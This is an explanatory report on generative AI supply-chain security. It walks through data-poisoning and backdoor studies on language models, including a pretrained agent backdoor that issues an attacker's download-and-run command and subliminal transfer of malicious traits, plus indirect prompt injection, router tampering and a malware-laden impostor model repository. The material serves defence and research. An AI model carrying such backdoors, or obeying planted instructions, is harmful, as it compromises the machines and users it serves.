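# Security of the Generative AI Supply Chain: Poisoned Data, Manipulated Outputs and Distributed Deployment

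## How a generative AI service is assembled and who can alter it

A generative AI service produces text, images, code or other content in reply to a request. It is usually the work of several organizations, though it looks to users like one company's product. One organization gathers training data, another trains the model, and others convert it, host it, connect it to documents and run it. Each of them can change the output the user receives. The service's supply chain is all the parties, data, files and services that contribute to that output. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) divides this supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure.

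One example of a generative AI service is a maintenance assistant on a factory tablet. A technician types that a coolant pump keeps tripping its overload relay and asks what to check before resetting the relay. A small language model on the tablet looks up the pump's manual and answers. When a question is too hard for the small model, the tablet sends it to a larger model in a data centre. The factory bought the app from a contractor, which did not train any models itself.

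### From web pages to weights

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer, a small program with a fixed vocabulary, cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a number. The model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

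The pump advice ends up spread across the model's weights along with everything else the model learned, rather than written in as a rule. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns that organizations may be unable to audit weights the way they can audit open-source code.

The training text comes largely from people the developer has never met. Some dataset publishers provide only a list of web addresses and leave the downloading to others, so an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can change what the next developer collects. Data poisoning is the placing of chosen material in the data a model learns from. The attacker may want to cause general damage or to create a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. The input that activates the backdoor, such as a particular phrase, is called the trigger. Ordinary tests rarely contain the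 trigger, so the model passes them. Developers also draw on their sources in fixed proportions, and the Coalition points out that an insider who can edit those proportions can amplify a bad source without changing any documents.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so the developer turns it into an assistant through post-training. The developer trains it further on example answers (fine-tuning), then has people compare pairs of its answers and trains it towards the ones they prefer. Many people may write and rate these answers, and they may work for someone else, which gives an attacker another way to tamper with the model. Long training runs save intermediate copies of the weights, called checkpoints. An insider can alter the latest checkpoint and force a restart, so that training resumes from the altered copy.

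### From the model hub to the tablet

Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model. The developer in this example published the weights on a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can post and download models. Nobody can recall them after that, because taking down the page doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

The hub distributes a model as a folder of files. Besides the weights, the folder contains the tokenizer, configuration files and often a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. It may also contain code that runs when someone loads the model, or an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts the main ones. All of these affect the output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that an adapter can change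 a model's behavior without altering the base weights.

The model is still too big for the tablet. Its three billion weights take up 12 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, which loses some precision but shrinks the model to about 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Third parties often quantize models and post the results, commonly as GGUF files, the usual format for running language models locally. *EvoCache* (2026) audited the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026. Of the 100 most-downloaded models, 61 were available from at least two independent publishers. When different publishers offered the same model at the same quantization setting, their packages shared no large file in 98.1% of cases. The contractor therefore cannot check one package by comparing it with another, since untampered versions differ too.

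A dishonest party converting a model can alter its weights in the process. The problem can also originate before conversion. NIST describes models that appear harmless at full precision but become harmful when quantized. Several parties may modify a model in turn. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face are of models that have been modified at least twice.

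The contractor downloads a package and builds the app around it, often starting from a sample project. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes how a developer may have good reason to trust the weights, yet take the surrounding wrapper code and metadata files from an example that a stranger posted.

### From the question to the reply

When the technician asks about the pump, the app first searches the factory's manuals, old work orders and notes from a supplier's portal. It then pastes the best matches into the model's input, next to the question and the contractor's instructions, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives all of this as one stream of tokens, with no separate channel for instructions, and NIST traces many attacks on language model applications to this lack of separation. Anyone who can edit one of the documents can put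 a false figure into the answer. They can also plant a sentence that the model follows as if the contractor had written it, an attack called indirect prompt injection.

The assistant is also an agent, a program that calls a model in a loop and lets it use tools. The model outputs a tool call, which names a tool and the inputs for it. The software then runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. Here the tools check the stock of spare parts and open work orders. A technician may notice an odd sentence on the screen, but the software runs an odd tool call without that check.

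Hard questions go to the cloud through an API router, a service that forwards requests to one or more model providers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) explains that developers use routers to manage access keys, cut costs and switch providers when one fails. The tablet encrypts its connection only as far as the router. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the router ends that encrypted session and opens a new one to the provider, holding the whole exchange as readable text in between. The router's operator can copy passwords out of the traffic or rewrite a tool call, and the tablet cannot tell a rewritten reply from the provider's own. Tampering can also happen without the operator's involvement. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that if many routers use a compromised gateway library, it puts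 malicious code in the path of every request they handle. The provider decides which model answers.

The reply then travels back through the router and the app's filters to the screen. If the technician rates it, the rating may go back to the people who maintain the application. Partly for this reason, *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts users among the parties to the supply chain.

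### Classes of attack

NIST classifies attackers on generative AI by whether they control the training data, the model, the resources the model reads while answering, or only the questions. Attackers who control only the questions are mainly a problem for the operator. The other three types matter more to the technician, as do attackers who control a machine that computes or transmits the reply, a category NIST does not list separately.

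| Attack class | Point of entry | Access needed | Effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning of pretraining data | Web pages and public datasets that the developer collects | Ability to publish or edit a page, or to buy a listed domain | Skewed answers, or a backdoor | As long as the weights are in use; derived models can inherit it |
| Poisoning of post-training data | Example answers and human ratings | A writer's or rater's account | Bad answers on chosen subjects, or a backdoor | As above |
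| Tampering during training | The developer's code, data proportions and checkpoints | An insider's rights or stolen credentials | Almost any change to the model | As above |
| Tampered weights or adapter | Model hub, or a third party's conversion | A hub account, the attacker's own or a stolen one | A backdoor or altered answers in a model that looks familiar | Until each user replaces the file |
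| Flaw that quantization activates | Full-precision weights on the hub | Ability to publish a model | Harmless original, harmful quantized copy | Until each user replaces the file |
| Altered tokenizer or chat template | Repackaged model or sample project | Ability to publish a package that others reuse | The model reads different text from what the user sent; weights stay intact | Until each user replaces the file |
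| Malicious code in a model package | Download and loading | As above | The attacker's program runs on the machine that loads the model | Until someone cleans the machine |
| Planted or edited documents | Sources that the app searches | Write access to one source | False answers or unwanted tool calls | While the document stays in the index, and only for questions that retrieve it |
| Altered replies and theft of secrets | API router | Control of the router or of its software | Rewritten advice or tool calls; stolen passwords | While traffic takes that route; a command that has run stays run |
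| Substituted model | Cloud provider or router | Control over which model serves the request | A weaker or different model answers under the expected name | As long as the operator keeps it up |
| Poisoned update in shared training | Devices that train a model together | Control of one or more devices | Lower quality or a backdoor in everyone's copy | Can fade if honest training continues |
| Tampering with the device | The tablet or its update channel | Physical access, or control of the update server | Changed model, app or sensor readings | Until someone restores the device |

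The remedy depends on which part of the service was altered. Deleting a false service note from the factory's index stops it from affecting new answers, but models pretrained on a poisoned web page do not change when the page is later deleted.

### Origin, computation and content

Defences against these attacks answer different questions, and a word like "verified" can hide which one somebody has answered:

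- Did these bytes come from the stated party?
- Did the machine perform the stated computation?
- Is the content trustworthy?

Hashes and signatures help users check where a file came from. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same hash. If the developer publishes the hash, the contractor can recompute it after downloading the file and compare the two. But an attacker who can replace the file on a website may also be able to replace the hash next to it. The developer can therefore add a digital signature, which is made from the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key made the signature.

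Signature checks have limits. A signature identifies a key, but someone still has to confirm that the key belongs to the expected company. Quantization changes the bytes, so the developer's signature no longer matches the GGUF file on the tablet. Most importantly, such checks only compare data with its source, as New Zealand's NCSC cautions in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* (2026), a guide issued jointly by cyber security agencies of eight countries. The checks cannot reveal a change made before publication. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned pages, the signed model will include any resulting backdoor.

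Computation is harder to check, because the tablet receives only the reply and cannot observe the machine that produced it. One approach uses a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor whose contents even the operating system cannot read or change. In a process called remote attestation, the platform hashes the program it loads there and signs a statement containing that hash, with a key that traces back to the hardware's maker. The tablet includes a fresh random number in its request so that nobody can replay an old statement, then checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. Xie and colleagues stress that attestation identifies the code but does not show that it is harmless. The hash is useful only if someone has audited the source and can rebuild the identical program from it. Physical attacks and leaks through timing or power use remain possible. Another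 approach, re-derivation, rebuilds an artifact, such as a quantized file, from its declared inputs and checks that the bytes match.

To judge whether the advice about the pump is right, people test the model, search it for backdoors, screen the documents or compare the answer with another source, because no cryptographic key or security chip can settle the question. Unlike a signature check, which either passes or fails, these methods give evidence of varying strength.

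A technician can get the wrong overload setting even if the weights carry a valid signature and the data centre attests to the right program, because somebody may have edited the service note in the index. Conversely, an unsigned GGUF file from a hobbyist may be a faithful conversion. Even within one question, a defence covers only part of the chain. The attested router that Xie and colleagues built protects the exchange from the router's operator, but their design assumes that the provider and its model are honest.

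### Why spreading the work adds points of attack

A company that ran its own model on its own premises, using documents only its staff could edit, would still depend on outside training data, but few outsiders could alter the rest of the system. The factory assistant depends on many more parties. If a correct reply requires all of them to be sound, and each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 4.9% with five parties (1 − 0.99⁵) and 18.2% with twenty. The 1% is only illustrative, and real failures are not independent, since one bad library can be in many routers at once.

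*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) observes that models, plugins, document indices and prompt templates may come from separate providers, each with its own update cycle. The combination that the contractor tested in spring may therefore no longer exist by summer. The Coalition notes that responsibility is hard to assign when something goes wrong.

Devices have weaknesses that data centres mostly lack. Anyone on the shift can pick up a tablet from a workbench, whereas a server is kept behind a locked door. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, add that mixed hardware complicates patching, weak processors limit how much encryption and monitoring a device can run, and unreliable connections interfere with authentication. The update channel is also a target, because a compromised update server can reach every tablet. Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, describe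 how roles also overlap. In a cloud service, the user, the model's maker and the hardware operator are usually separate. A factory that adapts and hosts its own model fills all three roles, so its staff take on security work that a cloud operator would otherwise do.

Local processing removes some exposure, because a question answered entirely on the tablet never leaves the site and the answer never passes through the router.

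That advantage shrinks when several machines share the work on one model. In split inference, different machines run different layers, so each machine receives intermediate results and can change them before passing them on. In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and send only model updates, which a server combines. The server never receives the data behind an update, so a poisoned update is hard to distinguish from one sent by an honest factory with unusual pumps. Sen and Dasgupta point out that masking individual updates, a common way to protect privacy, makes them even harder to inspect.

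## How poisoned training data changes a model

A model learns from a poisoned document the way it learns from any other. If a phrase occurs only in the attacker's documents, and the same kind of text always follows it, the model learns to associate the two. Clean data does little to undo this because it rarely contains the phrase. An attacker can also implant a backdoor in a finished model, or plant a false document where a model will retrieve it, but poisoned training data affects everyone who later uses the weights. The attacker's difficulty is getting documents into the training set, and enough of them that the effect lasts through the rest of training.

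### How outsiders get material into a training set

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already edit the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways an outsider could do so.

One way to poison training data is to buy lapsed domains that large image datasets still link to. Researchers examined ten such datasets and found that less than $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each. They bought a few of the domains, served no images and logged the requests. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used this method, and found none.

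Wikipedia was open to a different attack because it forbids crawlers on its live site and publishes regular snapshots instead. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. Articles were copied in a fixed order, so the researchers could predict when most of them would be copied to within about half an hour. From records of past edits, they estimated that well-timed changes could have altered 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they examined. They made no edits themselves and expected bans and rate limits to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

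Six of the datasets have since added a hash of each image, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool. But the check discards a lot of data. One dataset originally had 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. The researchers also told Wikipedia about the timing problem and suggested copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back until moderators had reviewed it.

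Poisoning even a tiny share of an image dataset can change how a model classifies images. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a dataset of 400 million, then used it to train a model that matches images with captions. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. In another test, also with 1,000 replaced images, they made the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion classify a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. This second attack could make the filter block legitimate pictures, but it would not change what the generator draws.

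Hashes are less useful for text from the open web because there is no trusted original to compare a page with. Language model developers get much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied whether an attacker could get poisoned text into that archive through comment sections, without owning any website. They replaced the comments in their own copies of archived pages with poisoned ones, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the result through the open-source filters behind Dolma 3, a public training dataset.

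Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. Software that extracts the text of a page kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and the filters then passed 5.5% of the pages that still had one. Multiplying the three (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13%, the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data. By comparison, all of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Online advertisements were useless to an attacker because the page source that Common Crawl saves doesn't include their text.

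### How many poisoned documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the percentage of training data the attacker controls. Researchers used to describe attackers in terms of that percentage, which made large models look safer because poisoning 0.1% of a bigger dataset requires planting more text.

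The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, nearly all of which are weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset. For each combination, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions, and they repeated every run with three random seeds, producing 72 models (8 × 3 × 3).

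The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. To detect it, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to the i-th token. A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was noticeably degraded at that level.

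The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 and 500. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the smallest model, a share more than 20 times as large.

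Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different behavior. They resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many into one training step made each example less effective. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behavior.

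The researchers then continued training the model on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison earlier, but they did not try to state a rule because they had only three mixtures to compare.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack as long as the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. The model still refused when the trigger was absent. The attack also depended on the number of poisoned examples when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

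*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) supports this with Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. About 50 poisoned examples were enough, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000 examples or 10,000. The paper also shows how much an attack's success rate depends on how success is defined. With the trigger present, the models almost always opened with "Sure", but only 60–80% of replies went on to give harmful content.

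Souly and colleagues did not turn their pretrained models into assistants, so they could not say whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. Producing gibberish is also an easy behavior to teach, and they left open whether more complicated behavior requires more poisoned data.

### A backdoor that survives post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. This post-training used only clean data and had three stages: training on example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The backdoor makes the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a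 program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time without altering the model again.

The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to put somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary-looking file path of a kind that would already exist on the targeted company's machines, so the attacker has nothing left to do once the poison is in the training data. None of the paths in the main test appeared in the poisoned documents.

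For each trigger, they wrote about 1,000 test prompts and had the agent answer each one 32 times. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of the 32 replies contained the attacker's command. They reasoned that an agent in daily use meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one such reply. They also reported how often a single reply contained the command, which better reflects the risk of one encounter. The table gives both measures after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

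| Model size | File path, any of 32 replies | File path, single reply | Rare string, any of 32 replies | Rare string, single reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Success rose with model size for both triggers, but individual runs varied a lot. With the file path as the trigger, success in the three 1.7-billion-parameter runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The largest model's successes must also have clustered in certain prompts and training runs. If each of its replies had an independent 1.8% chance of containing the command, 44% of prompts would have produced it at least once in 32 replies, but only 10.5% did.

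Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the file path, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after training on the example answers, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It was 30.2% straight after pretraining, before the model had learned the conversation format that the tests use.

Two control tests link the behavior to the poisoned data. Models trained the same way on unpoisoned data never issued the command, even when the trigger was present. Poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of replies to prompts without the trigger.

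Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning either, so a company choosing a model by its scores would have no reason to prefer the clean one. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, they exactly matched the reference answer 11.5% of the time in a test of writing terminal commands, against 11.9% for the clean model.

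### Comparing the two studies

Hu and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens in their main experiments, or 0.1% of 100 billion, which is roughly 240 times as many as Souly and colleagues used. They also tried smaller doses on the largest model, with the rare string as trigger. The lowest was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues' documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so this dose took 2,500 of them.

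| Study and model size | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | All training tokens | Poison rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 600 million | 250 | 420,000 | 12 billion | 0.0035% | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion | 250 | 420,000 | 260 billion | 0.00016% | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion | 2,500 | about 500,000 | 100 billion | 0.0005% | Attacker's command for 1.4% of prompts |
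| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion | 50,000 | about 10 million | 100 billion | 0.01% | Attacker's command for 0.8% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion | about 500,000 | about 100 million | 100 billion | 0.1% | Attacker's command for 20.0% of prompts |

Each command result in this table comes from one training run, measured after post-training with 32 replies per prompt. The results for the two lower doses are too close to rank, and the researchers attribute their odd order to noise. Still, the finished agent only rarely produced the attacker's command, although a similar amount of poisoned text reliably made a pretrained model produce gibberish. An exact command is harder to learn than gibberish, and the agent had also gone through post-training. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one simple backdoor in a model before it was turned into an assistant, and it would be a mistake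 to quote it as the number needed for backdoors in general.

The studies also test different things. In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues trained models of all three sizes on the same corpus, with the same amounts of poisoned and clean text. These runs show that a larger model is more susceptible when the data stays fixed. In practice, developers train larger models on more text, and these runs cannot show whether the extra clean text dilutes the poison.

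A few side experiments come closer to testing whether a fixed number of documents is enough for this kind of backdoor, because they matched the size of the corpus to the size of the model. With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five combinations of size and trigger tested. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters and 20.8% at 1.7 billion. The 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens that included the same number of documents, reached 0.8%. These results are too scattered to settle the question, with only one run at each size.

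### Poison in data that another model wrote

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) found that a student can pick up its teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits. The paper calls this subliminal learning.

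In one experiment, researchers instructed a small version of GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

Harmful traits also spread from teacher to student. The researchers used a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with unpleasant associations from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious answers to harmless questions about 10% of the time. The researchers also had the teacher solve school mathematics problems and kept only the correct, innocent-looking solutions. Students trained on those gave malicious answers about 8% of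 the time, compared with less than 1% for control students.

The effect depends on the two models having the same starting weights, or very similar ones. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose the teacher and student start out identical, and the teacher takes one small training step that changes its weights by Δ_T. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's output on any data, whatever its content, the change in the student's weights, Δ_S, satisfies Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0. This means the student's step never points against the teacher's, and except in a rare borderline case it improves the student on whatever the teacher was learning. The effect did not appear when the researchers pasted the number lists into a model's prompt without training on them.

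In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor can pass from one model to another this way. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained student models on number lists the teacher generated. The students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and for none of the other prompts. The students' training on these lists included no names or French text.

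However, the experimental conditions favored the transfer. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain much more information than the finished text. With finished text alone, the researchers needed 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000, and the French rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. In the main experiment, they also limited training to one part of the network, which strengthens the effect but is not standard practice. They present the result as proof that such a transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens in real products. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that number lists passed on benchmark-related knowledge but not a backdoor that makes a model refuse requests.

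This kind of attack requires a shared base model, so an attacker would have to know which model the victim starts from. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement by using ordinary instructions and answers instead of numbers. The researchers instructed a teacher model, one of Google's Gemma models, to favor a certain person, country or religion and to keep its answers short. They then deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the target. Models from other families trained on the remaining data still picked up the preference. After training on a dataset that favored Ronald Reagan, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B named him in 96% of answers to questions about its favorites. After training on a dataset that favored Catholicism, the same model named it in only 12%. Both rates were zero for models trained on clean data.

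None of the eleven data-level defences tested stopped the attack consistently, even when another model rewrote every answer. But the main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and half the examples were poisoned in the version with a trigger. Such high proportions suit an attacker who publishes a complete instruction dataset for others to download better than one who can add only a few documents to a web crawl.

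When Draganov and colleagues mixed poisoned examples with clean ones, the percentage of poisoned examples mattered more than the count. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the reverse, that the count mattered more than the percentage. This may be because they studied backdoors, and clean data almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so it does not counteract the poison. A general preference affects ordinary answers, which each clean example pushes back towards normal. Neither team tested this explanation, so for now it is safer to apply the fixed-count finding only to backdoors with a rare trigger than to all poisoning.

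### Larger models and filtered data

These pretraining experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, which limits what anyone can conclude about frontier models, which are far larger. But there is little reason to think that size protects them. In one study, a fixed number of documents was enough to poison models of up to 13 billion parameters. In the other, larger models were more vulnerable, up to 4 billion parameters. The three-billion-parameter model on the factory tablet falls within both ranges.

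Graf and colleagues, however, found that clean instruction training weakened the effect of poisoned data, especially in larger models. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favoring one company over a competitor. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model preferred the favored company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. The instruction training then reduced this gap from 19.0 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The poison had no trigger, which may be why ordinary training examples could weaken it.

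In later stages of training, the success of attacks shows no steady trend with model size. *ToxScreen* (2026) tried to install several kinds of backdoor in models of up to 70 billion parameters. Backdoors that cause wrong classifications worked well at most sizes, including 70 billion, but did badly in one 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Those that slant the tone of answers worked at 12 billion but failed completely at 7 billion and 70 billion. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also found that the success of fine-tuning attacks depends heavily on the model and does not rise steadily with size. One attack trains a backdoor in one language so that it also works in others. Earlier work reported near-perfect results for this attack on larger models, but it failed entirely on the models they tested, which had 1 billion to 4 billion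 parameters. Developers therefore cannot rely on size for protection or extrapolate the 92.7% linearly to a frontier model.

Filtering is a better objection, because both pretraining studies put their poison directly into the corpus. Graf and colleagues show that the filters would have passed 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments and 7.2% of the same pages with their natural comments. The difference is small, so most rejected pages failed for reasons unrelated to the poison. These filters assess each page as a whole, so one bad comment under a good article hardly affects whether the page passes.

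The form of the poison also affects whether it survives data cleaning. Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this step removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Rewriting is therefore most likely to destroy the backdoor that needs only 250 documents, because that backdoor relies on gibberish. The poison that worked best for Hu and colleagues read like ordinary prose, which makes it harder for a filter to detect.

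At a 0.13% chance of success per page, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider that feasible with automated posting. Their estimate includes attempts on pages that have no comments, and an attacker who skipped those would need only about 6,300 pages. However, the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters rather than the number of documents, the attacker needs about 8,400 comments in the final data instead of 250, and all the page counts rise by a factor of 34. Neither study separates the effect of the number of documents from the effect of their length. Spam protection on real websites would make the attack harder, and the private filters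 of large developers may be stricter or looser than those of Dolma 3.

The most alarming result, the 92.7% figure, would be the hardest to reproduce by posting comments. Its 100 million poisoned tokens would require about two million surviving comments, and therefore attempts on some 50 million pages with comment sections. Someone who can publish longer texts, or a whole dataset that a developer downloads and trusts, would need much less effort.

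## Tampered models and model files on public hubs

An attacker who publishes a finished model only needs people to download and use it, and doesn't have to get documents past anyone's data filters. When the contractor behind the maintenance assistant downloaded a model from a hub, four things could have been wrong with it. The name could have belonged to an impostor. A file could have contained a program that runs on the contractor's machine. The chat template could have changed the text that the model reads. Or the weights could have contained a backdoor. Each of these problems needs a separate check.

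### A familiar name on a stranger's account

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a repository name. Download tools fetch whatever is stored at that address without checking who runs the account.

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter (openai/privacy-filter), a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News (2026) reported that by early May someone had posted an imitation at Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The AI security company HiddenLayer found it on 7 May. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a page copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, except that it also told users to run a script. The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, that command installed a program that steals saved passwords,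 browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the command was stored on another site, the attacker could replace it without changing the repository.

The imitation reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two machine-generated patterns, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. Downloading the files did no harm unless someone also ran the script on a Windows machine. The number of victims is therefore probably far below 244,000, but the download count is not enough to estimate it.

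Hugging Face removed the repository. HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April, most of them named after well-known model families.

The account name would have exposed the imitation, but a hash would not have, because the files matched the impostor's own upload. The safest way to find the right account is to follow a link from the developer's own website to the hub. The fake page linked to OpenAI's genuine documentation, so a link from the hub to the developer's site does not prove that an account is genuine.

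### Files that run code

Some model files contain programs. The best-known case is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which PyTorch developers have long used for weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of those instructions can call any function that Python can reach, including one that runs system commands. Loading the file can therefore run an attacker's program before the model is even used. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function has by default allowed only a short list of operations, but older software and users who turn off the restriction remain exposed.

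The safetensors format removes this risk because its files contain no instructions to execute. Each file starts with a header that lists the shape and position of every tensor (a block of numbers, such as one layer's weights). The numbers come after the header, and the loader copies them into memory.

That protects the weights file but not the rest of the folder. A model with an unusual design often comes with its own Python code, which loading software is supposed to run only if the user has agreed. According to the cloud security company Aviatrix, versions 0.10.1 to 0.13.9 of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, had a flaw that made them run Python code from a repository without checking for the user's consent.

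Such code is also unsafe on a machine kept offline. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that tampered model code is enough to steal access keys and personal data from the examples a company uses to fine-tune a model on its own premises.

Hugging Face scans every upload. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the process searches for known malware and for vulnerabilities in binary files, checks for unsafe pickle instructions, and analyzes model formats. A clean result means only that these tools found none of the kinds of dangerous code they look for. The false Privacy Filter topped the trending list with its malicious script in plain view. A contractor can lower the risk by accepting weights only as safetensors or GGUF, reading any Python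 file before running it, and first loading the model on an isolated machine that holds no passwords.

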